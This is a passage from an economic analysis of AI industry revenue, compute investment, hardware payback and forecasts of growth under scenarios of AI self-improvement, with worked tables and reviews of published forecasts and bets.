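By the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of about $131 billion a year, equal to 0.4 percent of American GDP, though some of it comes from abroad. The whole sector's revenue is harder to work out because Google and Microsoft sell AI as part of much larger businesses.

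### Sales to customers and sales between AI firms

As in the data centre example, adding up revenues across the AI industry would count the labs' payments for compute twice. Customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI about $27 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute that quarter, and OpenAI spent about $12 billion if it spread its planned $50 billion evenly over 2026. Including those payments would raise the total from $27 billion to about $49 billion, and including the cloud companies' chip purchases would inflate it further.

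Sales between AI firms can also rise without new demand from customers outside the industry. For example, Anthropic's rental deal with xAI gave xAI up to $15 billion a year of revenue. A start-up that sells a coding tool built on Claude may also pass most of its revenue on to Anthropic. If the start-up sells the tool below cost, some of Anthropic's revenue comes from the start-up's investors.

Reported revenue also depends on how a company counts sales through cloud companies. If a customer buys $100 of Claude through Amazon and Amazon keeps $25, Anthropic can report $100 of revenue and record Amazon's $25 as a cost, or report only the $75 it receives. The anonymous *Private Company Research Note* describes Anthropic as using the higher figure, and repeats suggestions that its net revenue could be 25 to 30 percent lower. Some of these suggestions come from OpenAI, which has an interest in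 making its rival look smaller. At the October run rate, the adjustment would leave Anthropic with $57 billion to $61 billion, still more than OpenAI's annualised revenue. It would barely change Anthropic's growth rate, unless the share of sales through cloud companies was changing quickly.

### Where extrapolation breaks

Suppose an AI industry's annual sales start at $100 billion and triple every year, while American GDP starts at $32 trillion and grows by 5 percent a year in current prices.

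| Years from now | AI revenue | Compared with US GDP that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $100 billion | 0.3% |
| 1 | $300 billion | 0.9% |
| 2 | $900 billion | 2.6% |
| 3 | $2.7 trillion | 7.3% |
| 4 | $8.1 trillion | 21% |
| 5 | $24.3 trillion | 60% |

After four years, revenue passes $8 trillion, a quarter of today's American GDP. The growth in the first two rows after the start looks possible, since a sector can grow from 0.3 to 2.6 percent of GDP without much disturbing the rest of the economy. The trend becomes implausible over the next two years, when the industry would have to add another $7 trillion in annual sales.

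Some of that money can come from software and advertising budgets. OpenAI already sells advertisements, competing for budgets that now go to search engines, social networks and other media. But the largest pool is wages, which total about $50 trillion worldwide, so $8.1 trillion is equal to 16 percent of them.

In practice, AI would have to replace far more than 16 percent of wages for AI companies to earn that much, because a company has little reason to replace workers with AI that costs as much as they do. If customers pay a third of the wages they save, $8.1 trillion of revenue requires AI to replace $24 trillion of wages, or almost half the world total. If competition pushes the price down to a tenth of wages, AI would have to replace $81 trillion, which is more than all workers earn. Cheaper AI spreads faster, but it also reduces the maximum that AI companies can earn by replacing existing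 work.

New kinds of work could raise that ceiling. People may buy AI tutoring, research or entertainment that nobody would have paid a person to provide. But they would still have to pay for it out of their incomes, either by spending less on something else or by earning more.

Slower revenue growth would postpone the problem considerably. The next table starts from the two companies' combined $131 billion and keeps GDP growth at 5 percent.

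| Yearly growth factor of revenue | Years until revenue equals 5% of US GDP | Years until 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 7.0 | 10.9 |

Growth of 50 percent a year would be extraordinary for companies this large. Even if the economy did not speed up, their revenue could grow at that rate for about seven years before reaching 5 percent of US GDP.

### Can revenue pay for the hardware?

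Suppose that $1 trillion of hardware, roughly one year's AI capital expenditure, lasts five years. To earn a 10 percent annual return, it must bring in the same yearly amount as the repayments on a five-year loan at 10 percent:

yearly earnings = $1 trillion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10^(−5)) = $264 billion

To recover the cost of their hardware, AI companies need enough revenue left over after running costs such as electricity and maintenance. The amount they need depends on how long the hardware lasts and how quickly newer chips reduce its value.

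| Assumption | Earnings needed in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| Five-year life, level earnings | $264 billion |
| Three-year life, level earnings | $402 billion |
| A third of the money buys buildings and power supply that last 20 years | $215 billion |
| Five-year life, earnings fall by 23% a year | $397 billion |

The last row assumes that the rent on an old chip falls as fast as the cost of computing power from new chips, whose performance per dollar improves by 30 percent a year. In 2026, rents rose instead, which made old chips unusually profitable. If AI sped up chip design, rents would fall faster, and owners would have to recover the cost of their chips sooner.

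The two labs' $131 billion is half of the $264 billion, and they also have to pay for staff and electricity. But the labs don't have to pay for all of the world's AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15 to 20 percent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025. Meta and Google pay for many of their chips with the extra advertising revenue that better recommendations bring in.

The $264 billion also covers only one year's purchases. If the industry spent $1 trillion every year, by the fifth year it would be paying $1.32 trillion a year for five years' purchases. The table shows how fast the two labs' revenue would have to grow over those five years.

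| Part of the hardware the two labs pay for | If all their revenue goes to hardware | If half goes to other costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 25% a year | 43% a year |
| 100% | 59% a year | 82% a year |

The labs' revenue grew much faster than any of these rates over the past year, so today's revenue alone doesn't show that the spending can't pay off. But the rates in the table are enough only if capital expenditure stops growing. If it keeps growing by 70 percent a year, revenue must eventually grow that fast too, or debt will have to cover a widening gap between the two.

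Anthropic has already committed to a large part of this spending. EconoTimes reports $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages about $106 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized compute spending in the third quarter. Anthropic could comfortably cover these payments if its revenue grew 50 percent a year, but they would exceed its total sales if revenue stayed at its October level.

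### Better products and lower prices

Self-improving AI affects revenue in two opposing ways. A better model can do more valuable work, so customers will pay more for it. More efficient algorithms reduce the cost of each task, and competition tends to turn lower costs into lower prices.

Suppose having the leading lab's model do a task is worth $100 to a customer. A cheaper model does the task less well for $20, and the customer would pay up to $15 more for the better version. The leading lab can then charge at most $35, so the customer gains at least $65. Economists call this gain consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and its price.

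If research at every lab halves the cost of running AI, the cheaper model's price may fall from $20 to $10. The leading lab can then charge only $25 instead of $35, even though its model is as good as before. It has to sell 40 percent more tasks to earn the same revenue, and whether it can depends on how strongly demand responds to price. If instead only the leading lab improves, and customers come to value its model at $45 more than the $20 alternative, it can charge $65.

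A lab's revenue depends heavily on its lead over cheaper models. If AI sped up software research equally at every lab, users could benefit enormously while each lab earned very little extra revenue. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, are not too far behind the leading models and that demand for them may be surging. These open models limit what the leading labs can charge for ordinary work, though customers may still pay much more for the hardest tasks.

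The second half of 2026 provides some evidence that the relative quality of a company's models affects its revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to its models being weaker relative to rivals such as OpenAI's Astra. In October, Anthropic's run rate rose by $10 billion while OpenAI's sales were flat. These are only a few months of data, and other things changed too, including prices and the supply of compute.

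Lower prices haven't yet reduced Anthropic's revenue much. According to Nolan, price reductions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so if customers would have used as much AI at the higher prices, the reductions removed about a tenth of the increase there would have been.

SemiAnalysis estimates that AI tools can be worth five to ten times their price, which would mean that users keep 80 to 90 percent of the value. If that were true of all $131 billion of the two labs' revenue, the total benefits would be $650 billion to $1.3 trillion a year, or 2 to 4 percent of American GDP. Federal Reserve economists have found much smaller effects on productivity so far. Some of the benefit goes to people in other countries or isn't counted in GDP, but the estimate is probably more accurate for the best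 uses of AI than for the average use.

### Serving customers or doing research

A lab can use a chip to serve customers today or to improve the models it will sell later. It should move compute to research as long as the expected gain in later revenue is worth more than the sales it gives up.

A hypothetical lab spends $40 billion a year on compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $80 billion. Each dollar of compute used for customers brings in $4. If the lab moves $2 billion of compute to research, it loses $8 billion of sales. To earn a 10 percent return on the lost sales, it needs $8.8 billion of extra revenue a year later.

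Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues give a rough estimate of the gain. The lab's research compute has risen by 10 percent, and compute makes up about two-thirds of research costs, so research effort rises by about 6.7 percent. If algorithmic efficiency would have tripled over the year without the extra compute, it ends the year about 7.6 percent above that level. That adds about half a point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a half-point gain has recently been associated with about 5 percent more revenue. If the lab expected revenue to double to $160 billion, the extra research brings in about $7.7 billion.

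On these numbers, the lab loses slightly from the move if the gain lasts only one year, but gains substantially if it lasts two. The calculation is very uncertain, particularly because it attributes all revenue growth to better models. Self-improvement could change the decision. If AI researchers made each research chip twice as productive, the first-year gain would be about $15 billion, and the lab should move more compute to research. The main reason to stop moving compute would be that better models also make each chip serving customers more valuable.

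Labs seem to value extra compute highly. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its total compute spending, on short-term contracts at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. This helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million. Anthropic presumably expected the extra compute to be worth the price in sales or research.

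OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had risen 100-fold, which shows how quickly a lab can change its use of chips. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it can't exceed 100 percent. A rise from 0.1 to 10 percent, for example, would be a major change but would leave 90 percent for experiments and other research. The share can't keep growing at this pace, because once it passes 1 percent, it can't rise another 100-fold.

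The compute for OpenAI's additional coding agents may have come from experiments rather than from customers. Outsiders can't easily find out. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much labs spend on running AI for research, and they list this spending among the figures they want companies to publish.

### Slower revenue, faster progress

If AI research became much more productive, a lab might deliberately let its sales grow slowly. In the next example, a lab's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but the share of it serving customers halves each year.

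| Year | Total compute | Share serving customers | Compute for customers | Compute for research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| 1 | 250 | 30% | 75 | 175 |
| 2 | 625 | 15% | 94 | 531 |

If revenue per chip serving customers stays the same, revenue grows by 25 percent a year while research compute grows 13-fold in two years. Anyone judging AI progress by the lab's sales would think progress was slowing. More efficient algorithms could reduce the trade-off by letting the lab serve more customers with the same chips, but only if customers would buy the extra capacity at a profitable price.

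Such a lab would soon need outside money. Suppose it starts with $80 billion of revenue and a $40 billion compute bill. With price-performance improving by 30 percent a year, the bill reaches $148 billion after two years, while revenue reaches $125 billion.

Investors have recently provided very large sums. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at its stock market debut, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion. That money and the $146.6 billion of cash, investments and available credit Anthropic had at the end of September add up to about half of what it has committed to spend by the end of 2030.

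To justify what investors are paying, Anthropic would need much more revenue than it has now. PitchBook (2026) calculated that an earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. At the same ratio, a valuation of $1.5 trillion would require about $540 billion to $700 billion, or 7 to 9 times the October run rate. Sales would have to grow by roughly 70 to 80 percent a year.

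An investor could still accept a year or two of slow sales if research was going well. A 10 percent chance that a lab becomes worth $20 trillion is worth $2 trillion before any discount for time and risk. An investor who believes in that chance would worry more about the lab falling behind in research than about disappointing revenue. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's strategy rests on a similar judgement, and reads its filing as a plan to achieve recursive self-improvement because it would otherwise lose to rivals that do.

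OpenAI's position suggests that investors won't fund large losses indefinitely. Reports of its third-quarter operating loss range from $10.9 billion, in TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026), to $13.5 billion, in Landymore. Either way, it spent more than $2 for every dollar of revenue. Landymore cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target.

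OpenAI's stall wasn't a deliberate move into research, because the company wanted higher sales and didn't get them. Outsiders would have trouble telling the two apart from revenue alone, so a lab that chose research over customers would need to show investors what the research had achieved, perhaps while keeping the details from competitors. Anthropic has partly done this. Rijo reports that the company told investors it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

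## How should forecasts of compute and output change?

Forecasters should predict compute and output together, because a forecast of one constrains the forecast of the other. Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated compute. There is much less evidence that they underestimated economic growth.

### The investment share that two forecasts imply

Suppose one analyst predicts that purchases of new compute will keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and another predicts that output in current prices will grow by 5 percent a year. Each forecast looks reasonable alone. Rearranging the growth identity gives the compute investment share that they imply together:

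share after n years = share today × (growth factor of purchases / (growth factor of price-performance × growth factor of output))^n

If price-performance improves by 30 percent a year, the share grows by a factor of 1.83 a year, from 1 percent to 21 percent in five years. At least one of the two analysts is almost certainly wrong. The table shows the share after five years for other pairs.

| Yearly growth factor of purchases | Output grows by 5% a year | By 10% | By 17% |
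| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 5.4% | 3.9% |
| 2.5 | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| 3 | 51% | 41% | 30% |

The last column corresponds to real growth of about 15 percent with 2 percent inflation. Even growth that fast can't support a forecast that purchases will triple every year, unless chips also become cheaper much faster.

Most economic forecasts avoid this problem by leaving compute out. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 percentage points (Daron Acemoglu) to 30 (Epoch AI's GATE model). Eight don't discuss compute. Four mention that the compute behind leading AI models doubles about every six months, a trend that would multiply compute by a million in ten years. In one of those four, published in 2023, Goldman Sachs expected American AI investment to approach 1 percent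 of GDP by 2030. By early 2026, the AI boom had already raised spending on data centres and computers by 0.7 percent of GDP.

### Three forecasts checked

In a 2025 discussion for Epoch AI, its director, Jaime Sevilla, and its head of data, Yafah Edelman, extended current trends towards 2040. They expected the largest training run of 2030 to use 10^29 calculations, about a thousand times as many as runs in 2025. They also expected AI revenue to double every year until 2030, and economic growth to reach about 4 percent by 2030 and 10 percent around 2035.

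The training run would be easily feasible with 4 percent growth. About 29 million H100s, working at 40 percent of their peak speed, could complete it in 100 days. If the compute investment share stayed at 1 percent, the world would still have roughly 340 million H100e by the end of 2030, so the run would use less than a tenth of them.

The link from revenue to growth is weaker. If AI revenue rises from $250 billion to $500 billion in 2030, the increase would add about 0.6 percent to American GDP, even if all of it were new output. Sevilla and Edelman expect growth to rise by about 2 percentage points, so most of that rise would have to come from construction or benefits that customers don't pay for.

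Growth of 10 percent could also be short-lived. By a rule of thumb in the discussion, each extra percentage point of growth requires AI to automate another 1 percent of tasks that year. Keeping growth at 10 percent instead of 2 would use up about 8 percent of tasks a year. Epoch AI estimates that Americans spend 30 percent of their working time on tasks they could do remotely, so AI without robots would run out of them in less than four years. Sevilla and Edelman expect large numbers of robots by about 2038, just in time to keep automation going if everything went to plan, but they don't trust their own forecasts for 2040.

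Edelman suggests that investors will put about ten times AI's yearly revenue into building more AI. That has held up fairly well, since AI capital expenditure of about $1 trillion is 7.6 times the $131 billion of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic. But the rule can't last. If revenue reached $500 billion in 2030 and doubled every year after that, investors would be spending $40 trillion in 2033, roughly a fifth of world output. The rule would probably fail sooner, because larger projects have longer lead times.

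The second forecast, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman within a few years. Dean predicted the chips, spending and revenue behind the scenario, and enough time has passed to compare his numbers with what has happened.

| Quantity | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome or latest estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold |
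| World compute, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | Over 50 million sold, on trend |
| AI data centre spending, 2025 | $400 billion | About $420 billion |
| AI data centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | $755 billion |
| Leading company's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | About $54 billion (Anthropic) |
| Leading company's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | $50 billion (OpenAI) |

The figures for actual spending are the largest builders' capital expenditure, some of which is unrelated to AI. The figure for Anthropic's revenue is based on sales staying at October's rate for the rest of the year. With those caveats, Dean's forecasts were 5 to 25 percent too low. Chip purchases grow so quickly that a 25 percent error amounts to about three months of growth.

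Dean's forecast for 2027 also passes the share test, since $1 trillion of spending would be less than 1 percent of world output. In it, the world's compute grows 2.5-fold that year, while AI multiplies the speed of AI research by 4 in the first quarter and by 2,000 in the last. Dean expects AI-designed chips to make only a marginal difference by then, so almost all of the explosion is in software.

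That part of the forecast looks much too fast. METR estimated in October 2026 that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times its earlier pace. Dean's measure differs because it covers only research progress, but reaching 4 by March would still require a sharp jump. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that 2027 was the single most likely year for such an AI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) then moved their median date for full automation of coding about 3 to 5 years later, mostly because they had improved their model of how AI speeds up research.

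A newer forecast errs in the other direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025. The median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024. The institute's 2026 working paper, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives a median forecast of 2.5 percent for annual American economic growth. At that rate, the economy could easily afford to build the added capacity.

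But the builders already plan to spend more than the forecast implies. Adding 56 gigawatts at Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion each costs about $2.3 trillion. The five largest cloud companies' capital expenditure for 2025 to 2027 comes to $2.2 trillion, enough to pay for nearly the whole expansion three years early. Some of that money goes to warehouses, smaller sites and replacement chips. But even if only half of it bought new hyperscale capacity, yearly spending on that capacity would have to fall by more than a quarter after 2027 to stay within 92 gigawatts. The forecast therefore makes sense only for someone who expects the spending boom to end soon.

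The same panel was too cautious about AI itself. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030, but a model reached 33 percent shortly after the survey closed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds the same error across 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In the Epoch AI discussion, a forecaster said it wouldn't be surprising if AI solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, within five years, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

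These errors are a good reason to raise forecasts of capability, but a weaker reason to raise forecasts of output. Economists who expected little extra growth by 2026 have been roughly right so far, even when they underestimated the technology.

### Four cases

A joint forecast covers software, chips, the investment share and output in the same future. The next table shows four such futures for the world over five years, with real output growth in the last row.

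| Assumption | No self-improvement | Software only | Software and hardware | All loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.7-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold | 9-fold |
| Yearly gain in price-performance | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold for two years, then 2-fold | 1.3-fold for two years, then 2-fold |
| Compute investment share in year 5 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Yearly output growth | 3% | 4% | 5% | Rises from 3% to 15% |

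The starting points come from recent estimates. The latest year's chips make up 60 percent of the stock, AI capital expenditure is $1 trillion, or 1 percent of output, and the two leading labs have $131 billion in revenue. Everything in the table is illustrative except the 30 percent trend in price-performance. A ninefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency equals two years of progress at the recent rate. Without self-improvement, algorithms improve only as fast as compute grows, assuming that the return to research is one and research effort grows at the same rate as compute.

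The results are illustrative too:

| Growth over five years | No self-improvement | Software only | Software and hardware | All loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical compute | 15-fold | 15-fold | 39-fold | 180-fold |
| Effective compute | 210-fold | 900,000-fold | 2.3 million-fold | 11 million-fold |
| AI revenue | 18-fold | 19-fold | 20-fold | 70-fold |
| World output | +16% | +22% | +28% | +49% |

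Revenue here is the amount the two labs would need to earn for the hardware to recover its cost plus a 10 percent return, if they paid for half of the hardware and spent half of their revenue on it. It is similar in the first three cases because spending is similar. A software explosion could bring the labs more revenue than this, or competition could pass nearly all the gains on to customers.

The stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 119. Only the case with all loops exceeds that. AI progress can therefore speed up while chip growth slows, and a forecaster who saw that slowdown could wrongly conclude that self-improvement had failed.

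Output is also a poor guide to the software loop. The first two cases differ 4,000-fold in effective compute but by only about one percentage point a year in economic growth. A recession or an unrelated productivity boom could hide that difference in growth.

The last case is the least certain. Revenue reaches about $9 trillion, or 6 percent of world output. If better chips halved the rent on an old chip every year, revenue would be closer to $14 trillion. Yearly spending on compute rises 16-fold in five years. New chip factories probably couldn't keep up, so compute would grow less than the table shows.

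### Combining the cases

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that the economy grows by 15 percent a year and a 90 percent chance that it grows by 2.5 percent. Mean growth is 3.75 percent (0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 2.5), and median growth is 2.5 percent. Neither case has growth at the mean rate. The median would still be 2.5 percent if growth in the fast case were 50 percent instead of 15.

The fast case also raises the average forecast more over longer periods. After five years, the economy is 2.01 times its original size in the fast case and 1.13 times otherwise. The probability-weighted average is 1.22, equivalent to steady growth of 4 percent a year. The equivalent rate is 4.5 percent over ten years and 5.8 percent over twenty.

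Averaging across the two cases is more misleading when the forecast includes compute. If purchases of compute grow 2.5-fold a year in the fast case and 1.6-fold in the slow one, yearly purchases after five years are 98 or 10 times as large, with a probability-weighted mean of 19. Combining that mean with median economic growth gives a compute investment share of about 4 percent. But high compute and high output occur together, so the share is actually 12 percent in the fast case and 2.3 percent in the slow one.

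About half of the expected purchases in year 5 come from the case with a 10 percent chance. A power company that planned only for the median would be badly unprepared if that case happened. A finance ministry that budgeted for mean growth would overestimate its revenue nine times out of ten. Both could use the same forecast if forecasters published each case separately, with its compute, revenue, output and probability.

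### What forecasters expect

The most direct forecasts of self-improvement come from a small pilot by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, meaning a two-year period in which effective compute grows by at least the factor it grew by in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent and the median superforecaster at 8 percent. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to accelerate.

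The definition is very demanding. If the compute of the largest training runs grew fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grew 15-fold a year. To fit three such years of progress into one, as the definition requires, effective compute would have to grow about 3,400-fold in a year, compared with 26-fold in the all-loops case. The participants may have imagined something milder, and METR saw signs that some of them had interpreted the question differently.

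The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were closer together if tests showed AI outperforming people on month-long, open-ended research projects. In that case, the experts' median was 20.5 percent and the superforecasters' was 18 percent. They still disagreed sharply about changes in the wider world. For four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the experts' median probabilities were all above 18 percent, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people can agree about how AI research will go and still disagree widely about the economy.

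The 2026 working paper covers more people: academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group is 2.5 percent annual growth, compared with typical baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, economists give a 14 percent chance to exceptionally rapid AI progress, which they say could raise growth a great deal, but the median forecast doesn't show this possibility.

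Respondents to later surveys still don't expect an imminent transformation. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly nonphysical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. Sevilla and Edelman expected AI to be able to do all cognitive tasks by about 2035. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of each group in an institute survey expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like 2026. Jack Clark of Anthropic argues that U.S. GDP could reach $44 trillion by then under conditions resembling a singularity, close to the company's extreme scenario.

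Short-term forecasts are closer together. The Federal Reserve's median projection for American growth in 2027 is 2.4 percent, while Elon Musk expects AI to raise it to about 4 percent, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The economist Gad Levanon expects growth to average 3 to 4 percent through 2031 if there is no recession, according to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). Growth in that range could come from building data centres, so it would be weak evidence about self-improvement.

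Some forecasters have bet money on whether AI will cause explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which were agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000, and Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000. MacAskill's side wins if American real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

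At odds of four to one, the bet is fair if the chance is 20 percent, but either side's own estimate may be far from that. MacAskill's side would be paid after most people had become much richer, and the contract adjusts the stakes for inflation but not for income growth. If extra money matters less by then, they should want better odds than their beliefs alone would justify, so they may put the chance well above 20 percent. Moll's side only has to think the chance is below 20 percent.

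The condition is strict enough that Anthropic's extreme scenario might narrowly miss it. GDP grows by 15.4 percent in the scenario's last year, or 14.8 percent per person if the population grows by half a percent. By November, Moll's stake had doubled to $80,000 against $20,000, according to EconoTimes. The writer Dwarkesh Patel had joined MacAskill's side, and the economist Robin Hanson supported the other side.

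Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups may keep disagreeing because their starting beliefs differ, rather than their beliefs about AI. Forecasting effective compute and GDP together would help to test this. Two people who agree about effective compute but disagree about GDP must disagree about something that links them, such as how quickly firms adopt AI or how much weak links matter. They can then look for evidence on that point.

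### If compute growth slows

Slower growth in chips should change forecasts of capability as well as investment. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the effect on capability in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time.

In their model, the horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Less compute therefore slows progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. In the long run,

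growth of the time horizon = constant × growth of compute

with both growth rates in logs. If compute growth halves, growth in the horizon halves too.

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared different sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms are nearly the same and only the training compute differs. A common straight line on log scales explained 91 percent of the variation in the horizon, with some flattening among the largest models. Adjusting for the imbalance between model size and training data raised this to 95 percent. They don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

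OpenAI's spending projections, as of 2025, implied that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. In the model, this slowdown delays the point at which AI completes month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability from 2029 to 2033. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

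Self-improvement could shorten these delays, and an appendix to the paper gives a way to estimate by how much. In its model, research uses compute and labour, and the pace of algorithmic progress depends on a weighted average of their growth rates. The appendix considers human researchers, but AI researchers could take their place in the formula. Suppose labour has a weight of one-third and the return to research is one. Suppose also that the horizon starts out doubling every 131 days, as it has recently, and that a lab's compute growth then falls from fourfold to 1.6-fold a year.

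| Growth of research labour after the slowdown | Time for the horizon to double |
| --- | --- |
| 1.6-fold a year, like compute | 386 days |
| 10-fold a year | 234 days |
| About 390-fold a year | 131 days |

Tenfold yearly growth in AI research labour would offset a large part of the slowdown. Offsetting all of it would take even faster growth, which seems impossible to sustain for more than a year or two unless better algorithms let the same chips run many more AI researchers. If labour can't replace experiments at all, even that faster growth wouldn't help.

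*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will slow growth somewhat and that substantial automation of AI research is likely once AI can handle tasks that take tens of hours. Such automation is already under way at Anthropic. The date of any milestone depends mainly on the horizon's doubling time. A doubling time twice as long would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by 4.8 years, while a current horizon half as long would delay it by only 0.6 years.

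Recent progress doesn't fit strict proportionality very well. The horizon doubled about every seven months in the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, but by Tadepalli's figures it has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Compute growth hasn't risen nearly enough to explain the speedup. Reasoning models account for some of it, and AI's own research may account for more. Forecasters should therefore expect a compute slowdown to delay capabilities by less than the published four to seven years. Some delay will probably remain, because experiments still need chips.

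### What to watch

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) follows 12 indicators that should move if AI transforms the economy. For each one, the researchers fit a statistical model to data up to 2019 and simulate a plausible range for later values. A value above the 80th percentile of that range counts as mild evidence, and one above the 95th as strong evidence. In the latest reading, from July 1, 2026, six indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. In May, the counts were seven, three and two (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026).

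Six of the 12 indicators are above the 80th percentile, whereas chance alone would put about 2.4 there if the indicators were independent. But the simulations start from each indicator's level in 2010, so a rise that began long before the AI boom counts as evidence. Both strong signals, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuations of such long-running upward trends. The lab itself sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

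Some of the indicators can still help to tell the four cases apart, along with two measures from the AI industry.

| Observation | Cases it would support | Latest reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI keeps improving quickly after labs' compute growth slows | All three with self-improvement | Compute is still growing fast |
| New chips improve by far more than 30% a year per dollar | Software and hardware, or all loops | About 30% |
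| Almost all the cost of electronics goes to capital rather than workers, along the whole supply chain | Software and hardware, or all loops | Flat or slightly falling |
| Electricity generation grows unusually fast | Software and hardware, or all loops | Slight rise |
| Real interest rates rise well beyond their past range | All loops | High, within past range |
| Output and productivity growth break from their past range | All loops | No break |

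The share of electronics costs that goes to capital is especially useful for tracking the hardware loop, because it would approach 100 percent if machines could make chips, and the machines that make chips, with almost no human labour. Chip rents can't show this, because they rise whenever demand outruns supply, whatever the cause.

Interest rates could rise before output does if people who expected to become much richer saved less. But heavy borrowing for data centres would also push rates up, even if the investment failed. Rising electricity use is a similarly ambiguous sign of faster growth, since an ordinary building boom uses more power too.

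How much an observation should change a forecast depends on how many times more likely it is in one case than in the others. Suppose a forecaster gives the all-loops case a 10 percent chance. If an unusual rise in electricity generation has a 90 percent chance of appearing in that case and a 50 percent chance otherwise, seeing it should raise the forecaster's estimate from 10 percent to 17 percent. If a clear break in productivity growth has a 60 percent chance in that case and a 5 percent chance otherwise, seeing that alone should raise the estimate from 10 percent to 57 percent.
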